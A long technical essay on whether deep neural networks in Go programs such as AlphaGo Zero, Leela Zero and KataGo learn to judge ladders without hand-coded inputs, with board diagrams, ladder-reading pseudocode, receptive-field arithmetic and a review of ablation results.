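# Whether deep neural networks learn Go ladders and other tactical concepts without hand-coded rules

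## Ladders, hand-written ladder readers and learned evaluators

Go is a board game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. A ladder is a basic tactic in which the attacker threatens capture on every move and the defender can only run, in a diagonal zigzag, until the running stones reach the edge of the board or friendly stones that can help them. Beginners learn it in minutes, and for years programmers wrote a short piece of dedicated code to handle ladders in Go programs. The programs that have beaten the best human players since 2016 use deep neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers that developers fit to huge collections of games. Some of these networks get no information about ladders beyond the stones on the board. The question is whether they learn to judge ladders anyway, and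 if so, whether they have the concept in the sense that a beginner does. This is easier to check than most questions about what neural networks learn, because ordinary code can work out who wins a given ladder.

Strong players need ladders as much as beginners do. According to the Australian Go Association's *Advanced Ladder tactics* (2023), ladders appear at all stages of the game, and misreading one can lose a player the game.

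### Capture, and a chase across the board

Stones stay where they are played unless they are captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group (diagonal contact does not count), and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. Whoever fills a group's last liberty captures it and removes all its stones. A group with one liberty left is in atari, so the opponent can capture it on the next move. A player may not leave their own stones without a liberty, unless the same move captures opposing stones and so opens one. Bläser and Czerner (2026), in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History*, call such a connected set a chain and use "group" for looser formations as well, but only the connected set matters in a ladder, because its stones are captured together. The player who holds more of the board at the end of the game wins.

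Here is a ladder about to start on a 7×7 board. Black (X) attacks and moves first, and White (O) defends.

```
7  . . . . . . .
6  . . . . . . .
5  . . . . . . .
4  . . . . . . .
3  . X O . . . .
2  . . X X . . .
1  . . . . . . .
   A B C D E F G
```

The White stone at C3 has two liberties, C4 and D3. Black plays C4, which is atari, and White can save the stone only by extending to D3. The two-stone group again has two liberties, D4 and E3. Black has to take E3, because if Black takes D4, White runs to E3 and has three liberties (E2, E4 and F3), and no single Black stone can put a group with three liberties into atari. White then extends to D4, and the pattern repeats: Black D5, White E4; Black F4, White E5; Black E6, White F5; Black G5, White F6; Black F7, White G6.

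```
7  . . . . . X .
6  . . . . X O O
5  . . . X O O X
4  . . X O O X .
3  . X O O X . .
2  . . X X . . .
1  . . . . . . .
   A B C D E F G
```

White's last extension, to G6, gained nothing because it reached the edge of the board, and the group's only liberty is G7. Black plays there and captures eight stones. The same starting shape in the corner of a full 19 by 19 board would run for 63 moves and end with White losing 32 stones, with hardly any decisions for either side.

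If the starting position is the same except for an extra White stone at F6, the first eight moves go as before, up to White's extension to E5. Black then gives atari from E6 and White extends to F5, but this time the running group connects to the stone at F6.

```
7  . . . . . . .
6  . . . . X O .
5  . . . X O O .
4  . . X O O X .
3  . X O O X . .
2  . . X X . . .
1  . . . . . . .
   A B C D E F G
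```

White has three liberties, at F7, G5 and G6, so the ladder has failed. Giving atari from F5 instead would not have helped Black, because White would have connected through E6 with four liberties. The failed ladder also leaves Black's stones along the path thinly connected. A White stone at C5 would put both C4 and D5 in atari, and Black could save only one. A sensible Black player who had noticed F6 would not have started the ladder.

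The stone at F6 is a ladder breaker. The two positions are identical around C3, where Black has to decide whether to start the ladder, but the right decision in one is a blunder in the other. On a full board, the breaker can be fifteen lines away.

Human players can read a ladder without imagining every move. In the forum thread *What's it like reading out a ladder?* (2016), a 5-dan player, a strong amateur, recommends reading only enough moves to picture the two diagonal lines along which the ladder will run. A defending stone between these lines, or just touching them from outside, breaks the ladder. A stone outside the lines works differently from the one at F6. For example, if the extra White stone is at D6, Black's attacking stone at D5 ends up with a single liberty, and White gets out of atari by capturing it.

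### Reading a ladder in code

The only two ways out of atari are to extend or to capture an attacking group that is itself in atari. A complete ladder reader needs little more than this fact. Apart from bookkeeping, it consists of two functions that call each other.

```
can_capture(group):       # attacker to move, 2 liberties
    for each liberty p of the group:
        place an attacking stone on p, if legal
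        escaped = can_escape(group)
        take the stone back
        if not escaped: return TRUE
    return FALSE

can_escape(group):        # defender to move, 1 liberty
    for each move m that extends the group
            or captures a neighbouring group in atari:
        play m, if legal
        n = the group's liberties
        free = (n >= 3)
               or (n == 2 and not can_capture(group))
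        take m back
        if free: return TRUE
    return FALSE
```

If the defender's stones have three liberties after the defender's move, they escape. If they have one, they are captured, and if they have two, the attacker tries each liberty in turn. Farneback (2001) contributed essentially this routine to GNU Go, a free classical Go program, in *reading patch*. It replaced an older routine that took shortcuts when looking for captures of attacking stones and in which Farneback had found mistakes. With the new code, GNU Go solved 70 of the 81 problems in a test set on connecting groups, two more than before.

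A ladder reader needs little computation because it has few moves to try. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, but in a ladder the attacker has only two to consider and the defender nearly always has one. In the open, the attacker's wrong choice also fails at once, as D4 did above. Each step of the chase therefore takes at most four trial stones, two to rule out the wrong liberty and two to continue along the other, and the 63-move ladder takes roughly 120. *GoLadder.cpp*, the ladder code in the University of Alberta's open-source program Fuego, tries even fewer. If the defender would gain three new liberties by playing on one of its two liberties, the code places the attacker's stone there and skips the other, so an ordinary ladder becomes a single line with no branches.

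Fuego also has a ladder check that places no stones. *GoStaticLadder Namespace Reference* describes it as a fast test for uses where speed matters most, limited to ladders whose path is free of stones. The check is fairly close to what the 5-dan player does by eye.

Farneback points out that the routine is more reliable when it reports a capture than when it reports failure. A reported capture is certain, because the code has tried every defence. After a reported failure, the group may still be lost, since the routine considers only atari and a player can also capture by surrounding stones loosely from a distance. Both answers are exact, however, on the narrower question of whether the *ladder* works. GNU Go's general capture reader covers many more kinds of move and has to simplify deep lines by treating any group that reaches three liberties as safe. *Tactical reading*, a chapter of the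 GNU Go manual, notes that this assumption is still good enough for ladders.

Ladders are harder to read when they involve a ko, a shape in which the two players could recapture a single stone from each other forever. The rules forbid immediate recapture, so a player who wants the stone back must first make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. A ladder that depends on a ko therefore depends on the supply of such threats over the whole board, and is no longer a single line of play. Bayer (2002), in *arend_3_3.4*, reported a position in which GNU Go's ladder routine searched 300,000 positions and made the program extremely slow in an online game. A rule that abandons long ladders when they depend on a ko reduced the count to about 6,000. The rationale was that a player can't count on winning a ko while chasing stones across the entire board.

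Crâşmaru and Tromp proved, as Bläser and Czerner recount, that deciding whether a player can escape a ladder is PSPACE-complete on boards of arbitrary size and arrangement. That puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, and almost nobody expects a fast general method for those. The hard cases must be boards where surrounding stones repeatedly give the players real choices, because a forced line leaves nothing to search. The ladders that come up in games are easy, and a hand-written reader settles them exactly. These are also the ladders that appear in a network's training.

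### An evaluator fitted to games

A neural network has no hand-written rule that a group with three liberties has escaped. Its input is a stack of planes, which are board-sized grids with a number at every point. One plane may hold a 1 wherever the player to move has a stone and a 0 everywhere else, and another may do the same for the opponent. Convolutional layers then compute new grids, called channels. Each number in a channel is a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers at that point and its near neighbours, usually a 3 by 3 square, and most layers then set negative results to zero. The weights are the same all over the board. Modern networks arrange the layers in residual blocks, each a pair of convolutional layers whose output is added to the block's input, so the block adjusts what it receives instead of replacing it. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) introduced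 KataGo, a strong open-source program whose training began with a network of 6 blocks of 96 channels and ended with one of 20 blocks of 256 channels.

The policy network gives every legal move a probability, and the value network estimates who will win. Early programs used separate networks for these. Later ones use a single network that shares all the blocks and splits only in the last few layers, but the names are still useful for its two outputs.

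The weights start out random, and what the network learns depends on what the developers fit them to. They can fit them to human games, as Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) did in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on an internet Go server, each paired with the move a human chose next, and trained a policy network of 12 convolutional layers to assign as much probability as possible to those moves. On games outside the training set, the network's first choice matched the human move 55 percent of the time. When it played its most probable move each turn, without looking ahead, it beat GNU Go in 97 percent of games.

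One of the network's 36 input planes already marked the moves that capture in a ladder, and a program can win on general judgement while misreading the occasional ladder. The match therefore does not show that the network had learned tactics, including ladders, at least as well as a program that reads them exactly.

### Tree search and self-play

Programs rarely play straight from the network. Around it they run Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step is a playout. It starts from the current position and moves down the tree, choosing at every fork the move c with the highest score, which in Wu's version is

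V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √(ΣN) / (1 + N(c)).

V(c) is the average evaluation of the positions explored so far after the move, P(c) is the policy network's probability for the move, N(c) is the number of playouts that have gone through it, and ΣN is the total number of playouts for all the moves available at that point. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves the policy network considers probable, and it shrinks as those moves receive more playouts. When the search reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds that position, runs the network on it, and uses the resulting value to update the averages along the path. After the search, it generally plays the move with the most playouts.

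So the search relies on the network to decide which moves to explore. Wu's settings give an untried move the value of its parent position minus up to 0.2. If the policy network puts 99 percent on one move and 1 percent on another, and the favoured move's value stays equal to the parent position's, the formula gives the other move its first playout after about 500 have gone to the favoured one. During training, Wu mixes random noise into the probabilities at the top of the tree to help the search try unexpected moves. Ladders are awkward for this kind of search. One playout adds one position, so following a 63-move chase to the capture takes more than 60 playouts down the same line. If the value network misvalues the positions halfway along, the averages will steer the search to other moves before it reaches the capture. The hand-written reader avoids this problem because it considers only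 the chase.

Search also makes it possible to do without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program of 2017, from random weights and had it play itself. For each move the program ran a search of 1,600 playouts. It stored the position, the search's distribution of playouts over moves, π, and, once the game was over, the winner z, written as +1 or −1. Training then adjusted the network's move probabilities p and its value v to make this quantity small:

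(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner, the second penalises a policy that differs from the search results, and the third keeps the weights, θ, from growing too large. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which produce better games, which improve the network again. The first run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. The training targets are only moves and winners, so the network can learn about ladders only from how they affect the moves the search selects and who wins.

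### Where ladder knowledge can come from

How much a correctly played ladder shows about a program depends on which knowledge its builders coded by hand. GNU Go runs a hand-written capture reader on every group early in its analysis of a position and treats the result as settled. According to its manual, later estimates of which groups are weak and who owns which territory build on that result. When such a program handles a ladder well, the credit belongs to its programmers, such as Farneback in GNU Go's case.

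A programmer can also run the ladder reader beforehand and give the network its answer as an extra input plane. Maddison and colleagues did this, and so did the builders of the original AlphaGo, according to a passage from their paper that a poster quotes in *Deep learning and ladder blindness*. KataGo has ladder planes too. The network doesn't have to follow the reader's answer, since training determines how much weight the plane gets. It still has to learn when capturing in a ladder is worth a move, but it need not learn to tell a working ladder from a broken one. Liberty counts are a milder form of help. KataGo gets planes for groups with one, two and three liberties, the same counts that the pseudocode tests, but the current count is far from enough to tell how many liberties a group will have after thirty moves.

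The remaining approach is to supply only the rules. According to *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), the program's input consists only of the black and white stones, whereas earlier versions included a few hand-engineered features. This makes it a clean test of whether ladders can be learned, and early reports are mixed. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders surprisingly late in training, and *ELF OpenGo* (2019) found that its model, trained with an open reimplementation of the same method, never fully mastered them.

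Even in the clean case, the program can play with or without search. The raw network takes in a position and puts out probabilities and a value in a single pass, with no trial moves. Search plays trial moves using the built-in rules of Go, so captured stones are removed correctly at every position in the tree. Search also makes the program much stronger. Silver and colleagues rated the finished AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning three games in four, and its raw network at 3,055. With that gap, the raw network would almost never beat the full program, though it was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that used search to beat the European champion in 2015. In the experiment of Maddison and colleagues, the network with search beat the network alone in 68 percent of games at 10,000 search steps a move and 87 percent at 100,000.

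The full program can play a ladder correctly even when the raw network misjudges it, because the search may follow the chase to the end. Finding out what the network's weights contain therefore requires testing the network without search.

The network and the search are clearly separate when the program plays, but less so when it trains. In self-play, the policy network is trained to match the outcome of a search, so whenever the search finds by trial that a ladder fails, training pushes the network towards the same result without the trial. Training on human games is similar, except that the players did the reading. A raw network that judges ladders well has learned to predict the results of reading done outside it.

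## What a network would have to compute to judge a ladder

A network without search can't try moves. Its layers do the same arithmetic whether or not there is a ladder on the board, and that arithmetic has to let a stone fifteen lines away change the probability of the first atari. The network could do this in at least three ways: by remembering frequent cases, by detecting stones on the ladder's path, or by simulating the chase. Any of these can give the right answer for a common ladder, so telling them apart requires testing the network on less common ones.

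### Memory, path detection and simulation

In principle, a network could judge ladders by memory alone. As Garrido Merchán (2026) points out in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, a table with one entry for every position of a finite game is already a neural network, so the open question is how small a network can do the job. There are up to 3^361 ways to arrange stones on a 19 by 19 board, roughly 10^172, which is too many for any network to store. A network could instead store fragments, such as one starting shape with a breaker at one particular distance. A convolutional layer uses the same weights everywhere, so a fragment learned in one part of the board also works in another. But it doesn't carry over to other ladder lengths, because a breaker eight diagonal steps away makes a different pattern from one nine steps away. *ELF OpenGo*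 suggests that its network may have memorised specific situations, and Facebook AI (2019), which built the program, thought it likely that each extra length of ladder took extra training.

Path detection is the 5-dan player's method of looking for defending stones between two diagonal lines. Convolutional layers can do this easily. Let D be a plane with a 1 on every defending stone and a 0 elsewhere, and let A be the same for attacking stones. For any point p, let q be the next point up and to the right. Now add a channel r that starts at 0 everywhere, and let each layer recompute it as

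r(p) = max(0, D(q) + r(q) − D(p) − A(p)).

After k layers, r is 1 at an empty point if the first stone within k steps up the diagonal is a defending stone, and 0 otherwise. On the 7 by 7 board with the breaker at F6, r becomes 1 at E5 after the first layer and at D4, where White is about to run, after the second. Without the breaker, r stays 0 at both points because the diagonal leaves the board without meeting a stone. The running stones occupy two neighbouring diagonals and a ladder can go in four directions, so a complete detector needs several channels like this one, a small fraction of a network with 256 channels. *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes cross-shaped filters that cover only the diagonals, designed to make ladders easier to detect.

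Simulation is closer to what the hand-written reader does. One group of layers would mark the attacker's next stone and the defender's reply in some channel, the next group would continue from there, and so on until the running stones had three liberties or none. This takes more layers than path detection. The chase needs four moves to advance one diagonal step, so the 63-move ladder covers only 16 steps but contains 32 ataris. Even if a single layer could handle an atari and its reply, the simulation would take about 32 layers. That would just fit in the 41 convolutional layers of a 20-block network, but not in the 21 of a 10-block network unless the network handled several exchanges at once.

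Networks sometimes learn to handle several steps at once. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied how transformers, networks in which each position can use information from every other position directly, track a system that has finitely many states and changes state with each input. The obvious solution uses one layer per input. Liu and colleagues proved that the number of layers need only grow with the logarithm of the number of inputs, because one layer can work out what each pair of consecutive inputs does to any state, the next can combine two such pairs, and later layers can keep combining the results. A stretch of a ladder's path can be treated in the same way, since the running stones either get through it, escape or are captured. Combining sixteen such stretches would take four rounds. A purely convolutional network can't reduce the number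 of layers as much, because its information still travels one point per layer.

In their experiments, ordinary training did find such shortcuts, but the trained transformers did badly on sequence lengths that were not in their training data. A network that fails on unusually long ladders may therefore have learned a compressed simulation that only works at familiar lengths, rather than having memorised the shorter ladders.

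The pure forms of the three methods make different predictions:

| | Unusual length | Breaker moved by one point | Odd shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Errors at any length that was rare in training, long or short | Errors where breakers seldom stand | Errors unless the shape is common |
| Path detection | Correct as far as the layers reach | The answer changes where the stone leaves the path | Errors if the chase turns or the defender can capture an attacking stone |
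| Simulation | Correct up to a certain number of moves | Correct | Correct if the chase is short enough |

The extra White stone at D6 in the previous section's example, which rescues White from outside the two lines, is an odd shape in this sense. The forum thread *Combinatoric ladder* (2019) has a more extreme case, a 177-move ladder problem in the style of the Japanese professional Nakayama Noriyuki. It is almost three times as long as the 63-move chase, so the ladder has to change direction on the way, and a detector for straight diagonals would be useless.

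A network could combine methods. For example, it might detect stones on the path in general and memorize some common exceptions. Long ladders are also likely to be rarer in training games than short ones, so errors on long ladders are consistent with all three methods. Moving the breaker by one point is a better test, because the correct answer may change while the ladder's length and almost everything else on the board stay the same.

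### How far information travels

All three methods need the distant stone to affect the numbers at the ladder's start. A 3 by 3 convolution lets each point influence its immediate neighbours, including the diagonal ones, so information moves at most one point per layer in any direction. The input convolution accounts for one point. Each residual block, with its two convolutional layers, adds two more. After n blocks, the reach in each direction is therefore

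1 + 2n points.

The receptive field of a number is the part of the board that can influence it, here a square 4n + 3 points wide, where n is the number of blocks. A network with one block has three convolutions and a 7 by 7 receptive field, which matches the figure for three such layers in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021). Opposite edges of a Go board are 18 steps apart. Eight blocks reach 17 points in each direction and nine reach 19, so the network needs at least nine blocks to span the board.

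Wu's first KataGo network, with 6 blocks, had a reach of 13 lines, so its convolutions could not have carried information about a breaker 15 lines away to the start of a ladder. A network can get around this limit by combining numbers from the whole board, which the last layers often do and which KataGo also does in earlier layers. But an average over the whole board mostly preserves the amount of a feature and loses its location, which is what matters for a ladder breaker.

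Go players worked out this limit themselves. In *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018), a thread about an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, one player blamed the network's range for a misplayed ladder of about eight points. The player thought the ladder was just within range but its consequences probably weren't. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, another player expected networks of 5 or 6 blocks to need search for almost the entire ladder, and networks of 20 or 40 blocks to evaluate all of it without search.

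The expectation about small networks follows from the arithmetic, but the one about large networks does not, because reach only means that a stone *can* have an effect. In a network with an input convolution and nine blocks, a route from an input point to an output point has 19 steps, each of which moves to a neighbouring point or stays put. There are 361 such routes between opposite corners of the board, and about 17 quadrillion between a point in the middle and itself, ignoring the edges. With random weights, nearby stones therefore have far more influence than distant ones. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports that influence falls off from the centre like a bell curve, and that the area with a noticeable effect is only a fraction of the theoretical one. Training can strengthen the few routes that matter, and the r channel above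 uses only the straight diagonal. But training has to find those routes first, and the signal that would point to them starts out very faint.

In a nine-block network, information from the far corner of the board arrives only in the last layer or two, too late to be combined with much else. A deeper network has layers left to use that information, and it has more of them if it detects ladder breakers early. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* reports a ladder-breaker channel in Leela Zero about as early as the receptive fields allow.

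Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, provide the clearest evidence that reach alone isn't enough. They trained two 10-block networks on the same million games between strong amateurs. One was purely convolutional, with a reach of 21 points, more than the board requires, and it recognised ladders in human games with 59 percent accuracy. The other had three transformer blocks among its ten, and its accuracy was 80 percent. Both networks could connect any two points on the board, so the difference must come from how easily training finds the connection and what the layers can do with it.

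### Ladders on ever larger boards

Path detection works on ordinary ladders because neither player has a real choice. Crâşmaru and Tromp built the hard cases in *Ladders Are PSPACE-Complete* (2001) from ladders that do offer choices. Their proof closely follows Lichtenstein and Sipser's older proof about Go in general, in *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard*.

That proof starts from a logical formula. Two players take turns setting its variables to true or false, one trying to make the whole formula true and the other false. Working out who wins is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Lichtenstein and Sipser turned every such formula into a game in which players move a marker along the arrows of a diagram without revisiting a point. They redrew the diagram so that no arrows cross, then rebuilt it out of Go stones so that the winner depends on whether one large group dies. Crâşmaru and Tromp simplified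 the construction by using a ladder, in which the running stones escape or die depending on who wins the formula game. A fast method for judging all ladders would therefore give a fast method for solving all these formulas and, through them, every problem in PSPACE.

For the translation to work, both sides must have choices during the chase. The attacker can have one where either atari keeps the ladder going. In a mailing-list thread opened by Castelán Castro (2018), *Paper "Complexity of Go" by Robson*, Tromp notes that the defender's choices must come from captures, the only alternative to extending. Crâşmaru adds that the proof doesn't need ko. Tromp also suspects, but hasn't proved, that ladders in which the attacker loses no stones are in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the board's size. The ladders in the previous section's diagrams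 meet this condition.

The reach formula implies that a purely convolutional network with a fixed number of layers can't judge every ladder, because on a large enough board the breaker is too far away. Transformers don't have this distance limit, but Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer of fixed depth and modest numerical precision can compute no more than a circuit with a constant number of layers of threshold gates. An ordinary computer can simulate such a circuit using memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input size. PSPACE-complete problems, including ladders, provably need more memory than that, so no such transformer can correctly judge every ladder on every size of board. Adding layers in proportion to the board's width wouldn't be enough either, unless P and PSPACE are equal, which hardly anyone believes.

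These results concern boards that grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that theirs are asymptotic, so a practical transformer might still solve hard problems on small inputs. The textbook *Winning Ways*, as quoted in *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles*, holds that a hardness proof for a game "says little about the difficulties of calculating good strategies". Hard ladders barely fit on a 19 by 19 board. In *Combinatoric ladder*, Wu, who posts as lightvector, set out to build one that would be hard to read by brute force. The defender gets six nearly independent branches and can choose how far to run in each before moving to the next, with between 10 and 20 options per branch. That makes millions of positions to check, which a computer can still manage. Wu estimates that most whole-board ladders take a few hundred to a few thousand.

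In Garrido Merchán's experiments, language models wrote every weight of small game-playing networks directly from the rules, without any training. The networks played perfectly where a single pass could check the right move locally. In two chess endgames, they succeeded in 84.9 and 100 percent of cases when the task was a single-move tactic, but in only 0.57 and 9.13 percent when they had to play the endgame out. The results suggest that ordinary ladders are closer to the local case. They take many moves, as the endgames do, but a network could judge them by checking a diagonal for stones. A network built as a lookup table played both endgames perfectly, so networks can represent the solutions. The low scores show how hard it is to find a compact solution when the game has no simple test.

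### Whether search loses its way in a long chase

Facebook AI also attributed ladder mistakes to the search. It argued that tree search is probabilistic, so the chance of picking every correct move in a long sequence is low even if each one is likely. If each correct move has a probability of 0.9, the chance of picking 30 in a row is 0.9^30, or about 0.04, and the chance of picking 60 in a row is about 0.002.

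Tree search selects moves deterministically and keeps the tree that earlier playouts have built, so a playout can extend an existing line instead of sampling a new one from the start. If one playout has added the fiftieth move of a ladder, the next can follow the same fifty moves and add the fifty-first. If the policy network puts nearly all its probability on the ladder moves, about 60 playouts can read 60 moves.

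However, the policy has to be very sharp. If the value network rates all positions the same and untried moves get no deduction, a move's score depends only on P/(1 + N), its probability divided by one more than its number of playouts. If the ladder move is at least 60 times as probable as any alternative at every step, the line reaches 60 moves before any alternative gets its first playout. If the ladder move has a probability of 90 percent and a single alternative has 10 percent, the alternative gets roughly one playout for every nine that go to the ladder move. These extra playouts compound from step to step, so 30 moves take about 130 playouts and 60 moves about 3,100. The multiplication therefore still applies when the policy is less certain, but it raises the number of playouts needed rather than the chance of failure.

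Real positions differ in value, which can help the search. Most alternatives to a ladder move are plain blunders, and if the value network scores them low, the search wastes little effort on them. With a good value network, the search may not even need to reach the end of the chase. If the network rates the position as bad for the attacker ten moves into a broken ladder, the search can stop there, as the player in *How LZ reads out ladders* observed.

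A wrong value can draw playouts away from the ladder move. Suppose the policy gives the ladder move 90 percent and one alternative 10 percent. The alternative is no better, but the value network rates the positions along the chase 0.2 too low for the attacker, on a scale from −1 to 1. With Wu's formula, the ladder move then gets only about 200 of 1,600 playouts, and a similar loss can occur at each of the attacker's later moves. This may partly explain why *ELF OpenGo* still made ladder mistakes with 6,400 playouts a move, though fewer than with 1,600.

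Self-play training teaches the raw network to predict what the search would have found. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, said in a 2026 interview (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Eric Jang*) that a network of about ten layers, which can take only ten steps in sequence, closely approximates a search that seemed nearly intractable. Jang finds this profound and very disturbing. Jang's explanation is that the winner of a game is a large-scale fact about many possible futures and can be predictable even if the exact board a hundred moves later isn't, much as one can forecast a hurricane's track without knowing the wind at every point.

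This is plausible for territory and for the general balance of a game, but it doesn't fit ladders well. A ladder has one relevant line of play, and a single stone at the far end reverses the result, so there is nothing to average. If a shallow network can replace deep search here, it is because it can judge the ladder by checking for a defending stone on the path. Ten convolutional layers would still extend that check only ten points, about half the width of the board. The network also has no ladder results to learn from until some searches have followed ladders to the end.

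### Four senses of having the concept

Whether a network "has the concept" of a ladder depends on the standard used. The weakest standard is that it starts ladders that work and avoids those that don't, in positions like those in its training games. A network can meet this standard by memory alone, and a full program with search needs even less from its network.

A stronger requirement is that the network generalises, meaning that it also judges ladders correctly when their lengths, breakers or shapes were not in its training data. Generalisation is a matter of degree, since a path detector works well for breakers in new places but badly for chases that turn a corner.

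The other two senses are about the inside of the network. The network represents a ladder's outcome if the numbers in its channels differ consistently between working and broken ladders. Researchers test for this by training a probe, a small classifier, to read the outcome from those numbers while the network stays fixed. The network uses that representation if the representation influences its moves. Researchers test for this by changing the numbers and watching the output. If they erase the trace of a ladder breaker from the channels and leave the rest of the position alone, a network that relies on the trace should start a ladder it would otherwise have avoided.

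A network can satisfy some of these requirements and not others. If it receives a hand-coded ladder input, its first layers will contain a perfect record of which ladders work, but it may learn in training to ignore that plane and so represent the outcome without using it. A network built around the r channel always uses its representation, but still loses stones whenever the defender escapes by capturing. A beginner who has just learned ladders can, with patience, follow a straight one of any length, but might well miss that capture too.

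## Programs built with and without ladder inputs

Since 2014, developers of Go programs have added ladder inputs to their networks, removed them and added them again. If a network could learn ladders just as well from the stones alone, these inputs would not affect how it handles ladders. Few published comparisons test ladder handling directly. Most measure how often a network predicts the right move or how many games a program wins, and they tend to change several inputs at once.

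### Which networks had which inputs

| Program | Ladder planes | Liberty planes | Training games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of Maddison and colleagues, 2014 | 1: moves that capture in a ladder | 4 for current liberties, 6 for liberties after a move | Human |
| AlphaGo, up to the Master version of 2017 | 2: moves that capture in a ladder, moves that escape from one | Current liberties and liberties after a move | Human, then self-play |
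| AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero, from 2017 | None | None | Self-play |
| KataGo, 2020 | 4 | 3 | Self-play |

Maddison and colleagues write that their ladder plane brought a small benefit and that their results would be qualitatively similar without it. They give no accuracy for a network that lacks only this plane. The closest comparison is a side experiment on symmetry that left out 27 of the 36 planes, including the ladder plane. A network of 6 layers with 192 channels then matched the human move in 49.6 percent of positions, while a narrower network of 6 layers with 128 channels and all the planes matched it in 51.2 percent. The missing planes were clearly useful, but most of them described the player's rank, recent moves, captures and liberties.

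Even an isolated measurement of the ladder plane's effect on accuracy would show little about how well a network handles ladders. Suppose the right move depends on a ladder in one position out of 500. A network that got every one of these positions wrong would lose only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, less than the 0.7 points that separated the 10-layer network from the 12-layer one. The 12-layer network also had a reach of only 13 or 14 board points, so without the plane it could not have accounted for a ladder breaker fifteen lines away. "Qualitatively similar" can therefore only describe move prediction in general.

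AlphaGo had one input plane for ladder captures and another for ladder escapes. A poster in the *Leela Zero progress thread* says that Master, the version DeepMind built shortly before AlphaGo Zero, still had both. AlphaGo Zero had neither, and Leela Zero's creator copied its method as closely as possible. The poster considered leaving out the planes a design choice, made because it is more elegant for a program to learn everything itself, not because it plays better that way. Another player in the thread thought that Leela Zero was mostly superhuman by then, but that ladders still sometimes ruined its games, even with 40-block networks. Those networks have a reach of 81 points, so distance alone can't explain the mistakes.

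AlphaGo Zero had no ladder inputs and became stronger than AlphaGo Master, so a program can reach the top level without them. But it learned ladders surprisingly late in training, and its search could correct its network's mistakes.

KataGo went back to ladder inputs. Wu lists 18 input planes, seven of which concern ladders and liberties:

- stones in groups with exactly one liberty
- stones in groups with exactly two liberties
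- stones in groups with exactly three liberties
- stones that a ladder can capture in the current position
- stones that a ladder could capture one turn ago
- stones that a ladder could capture two turns ago
- points where the player to move can catch opposing stones in a ladder

Ordinary code fills in the ladder planes by running a ladder reader on every group with one or two liberties. KataGo has no plane for escaping moves or ladder breakers, but the network can infer some of this from the other planes. For example, if stones were marked one turn ago and are unmarked now, the last move probably broke the ladder. The code also records the ladder's result where the ladder starts, so the network doesn't have to connect those stones to a breaker far across the board.

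### KataGo's test without game-specific inputs

Wu measured how much each of KataGo's new techniques contributed by running ablations, which are training runs with one component removed. Each took about two days. One run removed every input except the stones, the recent moves and the rules in force. Wu then rated networks from all the runs by having them play about 147,000 games against each other.

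After the same amount of computing, the main run reached 1,329 Elo and the run without the game-specific inputs reached 1,168. With a gap of 161 points, the stronger program wins about 72 percent of games. The run without the inputs needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength. The increase was similar when Wu removed the layers that pool information from the whole board (1.60 times) and when he removed the extra training targets for score and territory (1.65 times).

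This is good evidence that some hand-coded knowledge speeds up learning, even in a program that starts from random play. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from ladders, because the same run also went without the three liberty planes, two planes marking areas that a player holds for certain, a number that helps with close scores, and two minor rules about passing at the end of the game. In principle, the liberty planes could account for most of the 161 points.

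Measuring how much each component contributed to the 161 points would take many more runs, because chance affects how strong a network becomes. Wu had seen this in GoNN, an earlier sandbox for Go network experiments published under the name lightvector. Two networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data ended up 34 Elo apart, and another such pair 74 Elo apart. A difference of 161 is probably too large to be luck, but a single run without the ladder planes could easily give a misleading estimate of their effect.

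The length of the runs matters too. In KataGo's main run, self-play moved from 6 blocks to 10 after about 0.75 days and to 15 after about 1.75 days. If the ablations followed a similar schedule, they spent much of their two days on networks whose reach barely spanned the board or fell short of it. (KataGo's first convolution is 5 by 5 rather than 3 by 3, so the 6-block network reaches 14 points, one more than the formula in the previous section gives.) I expect ladder planes to help most at this stage, when the network has no other way to get the information. The ablation didn't test whether they still help a large network after years of training.

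A more recent project, vibego, also varies KataGo's inputs. Land released it in 2026 as a collection of very small Go networks trained on one graphics processor with public data. The study's control network, described in *vibego-b7c106nbt*, receives 14 of KataGo's current 22 input planes and two numbers about the game as a whole. The description doesn't name the eight omitted planes and reports no comparison of networks with and without ladder inputs.

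Such a comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because Land trained the network to imitate a larger KataGo network that has ladder input planes. Even without those planes, the smaller network would learn from outputs computed with the help of ladder-reading code, which is easier than discovering ladders from wins and losses.

### Experiments on ladders alone

Wu's GoNN experiments isolated the effect of ladders from other factors. Wu ran them in late 2017 and early 2018, before KataGo, and trained most of the networks to predict moves in human games.

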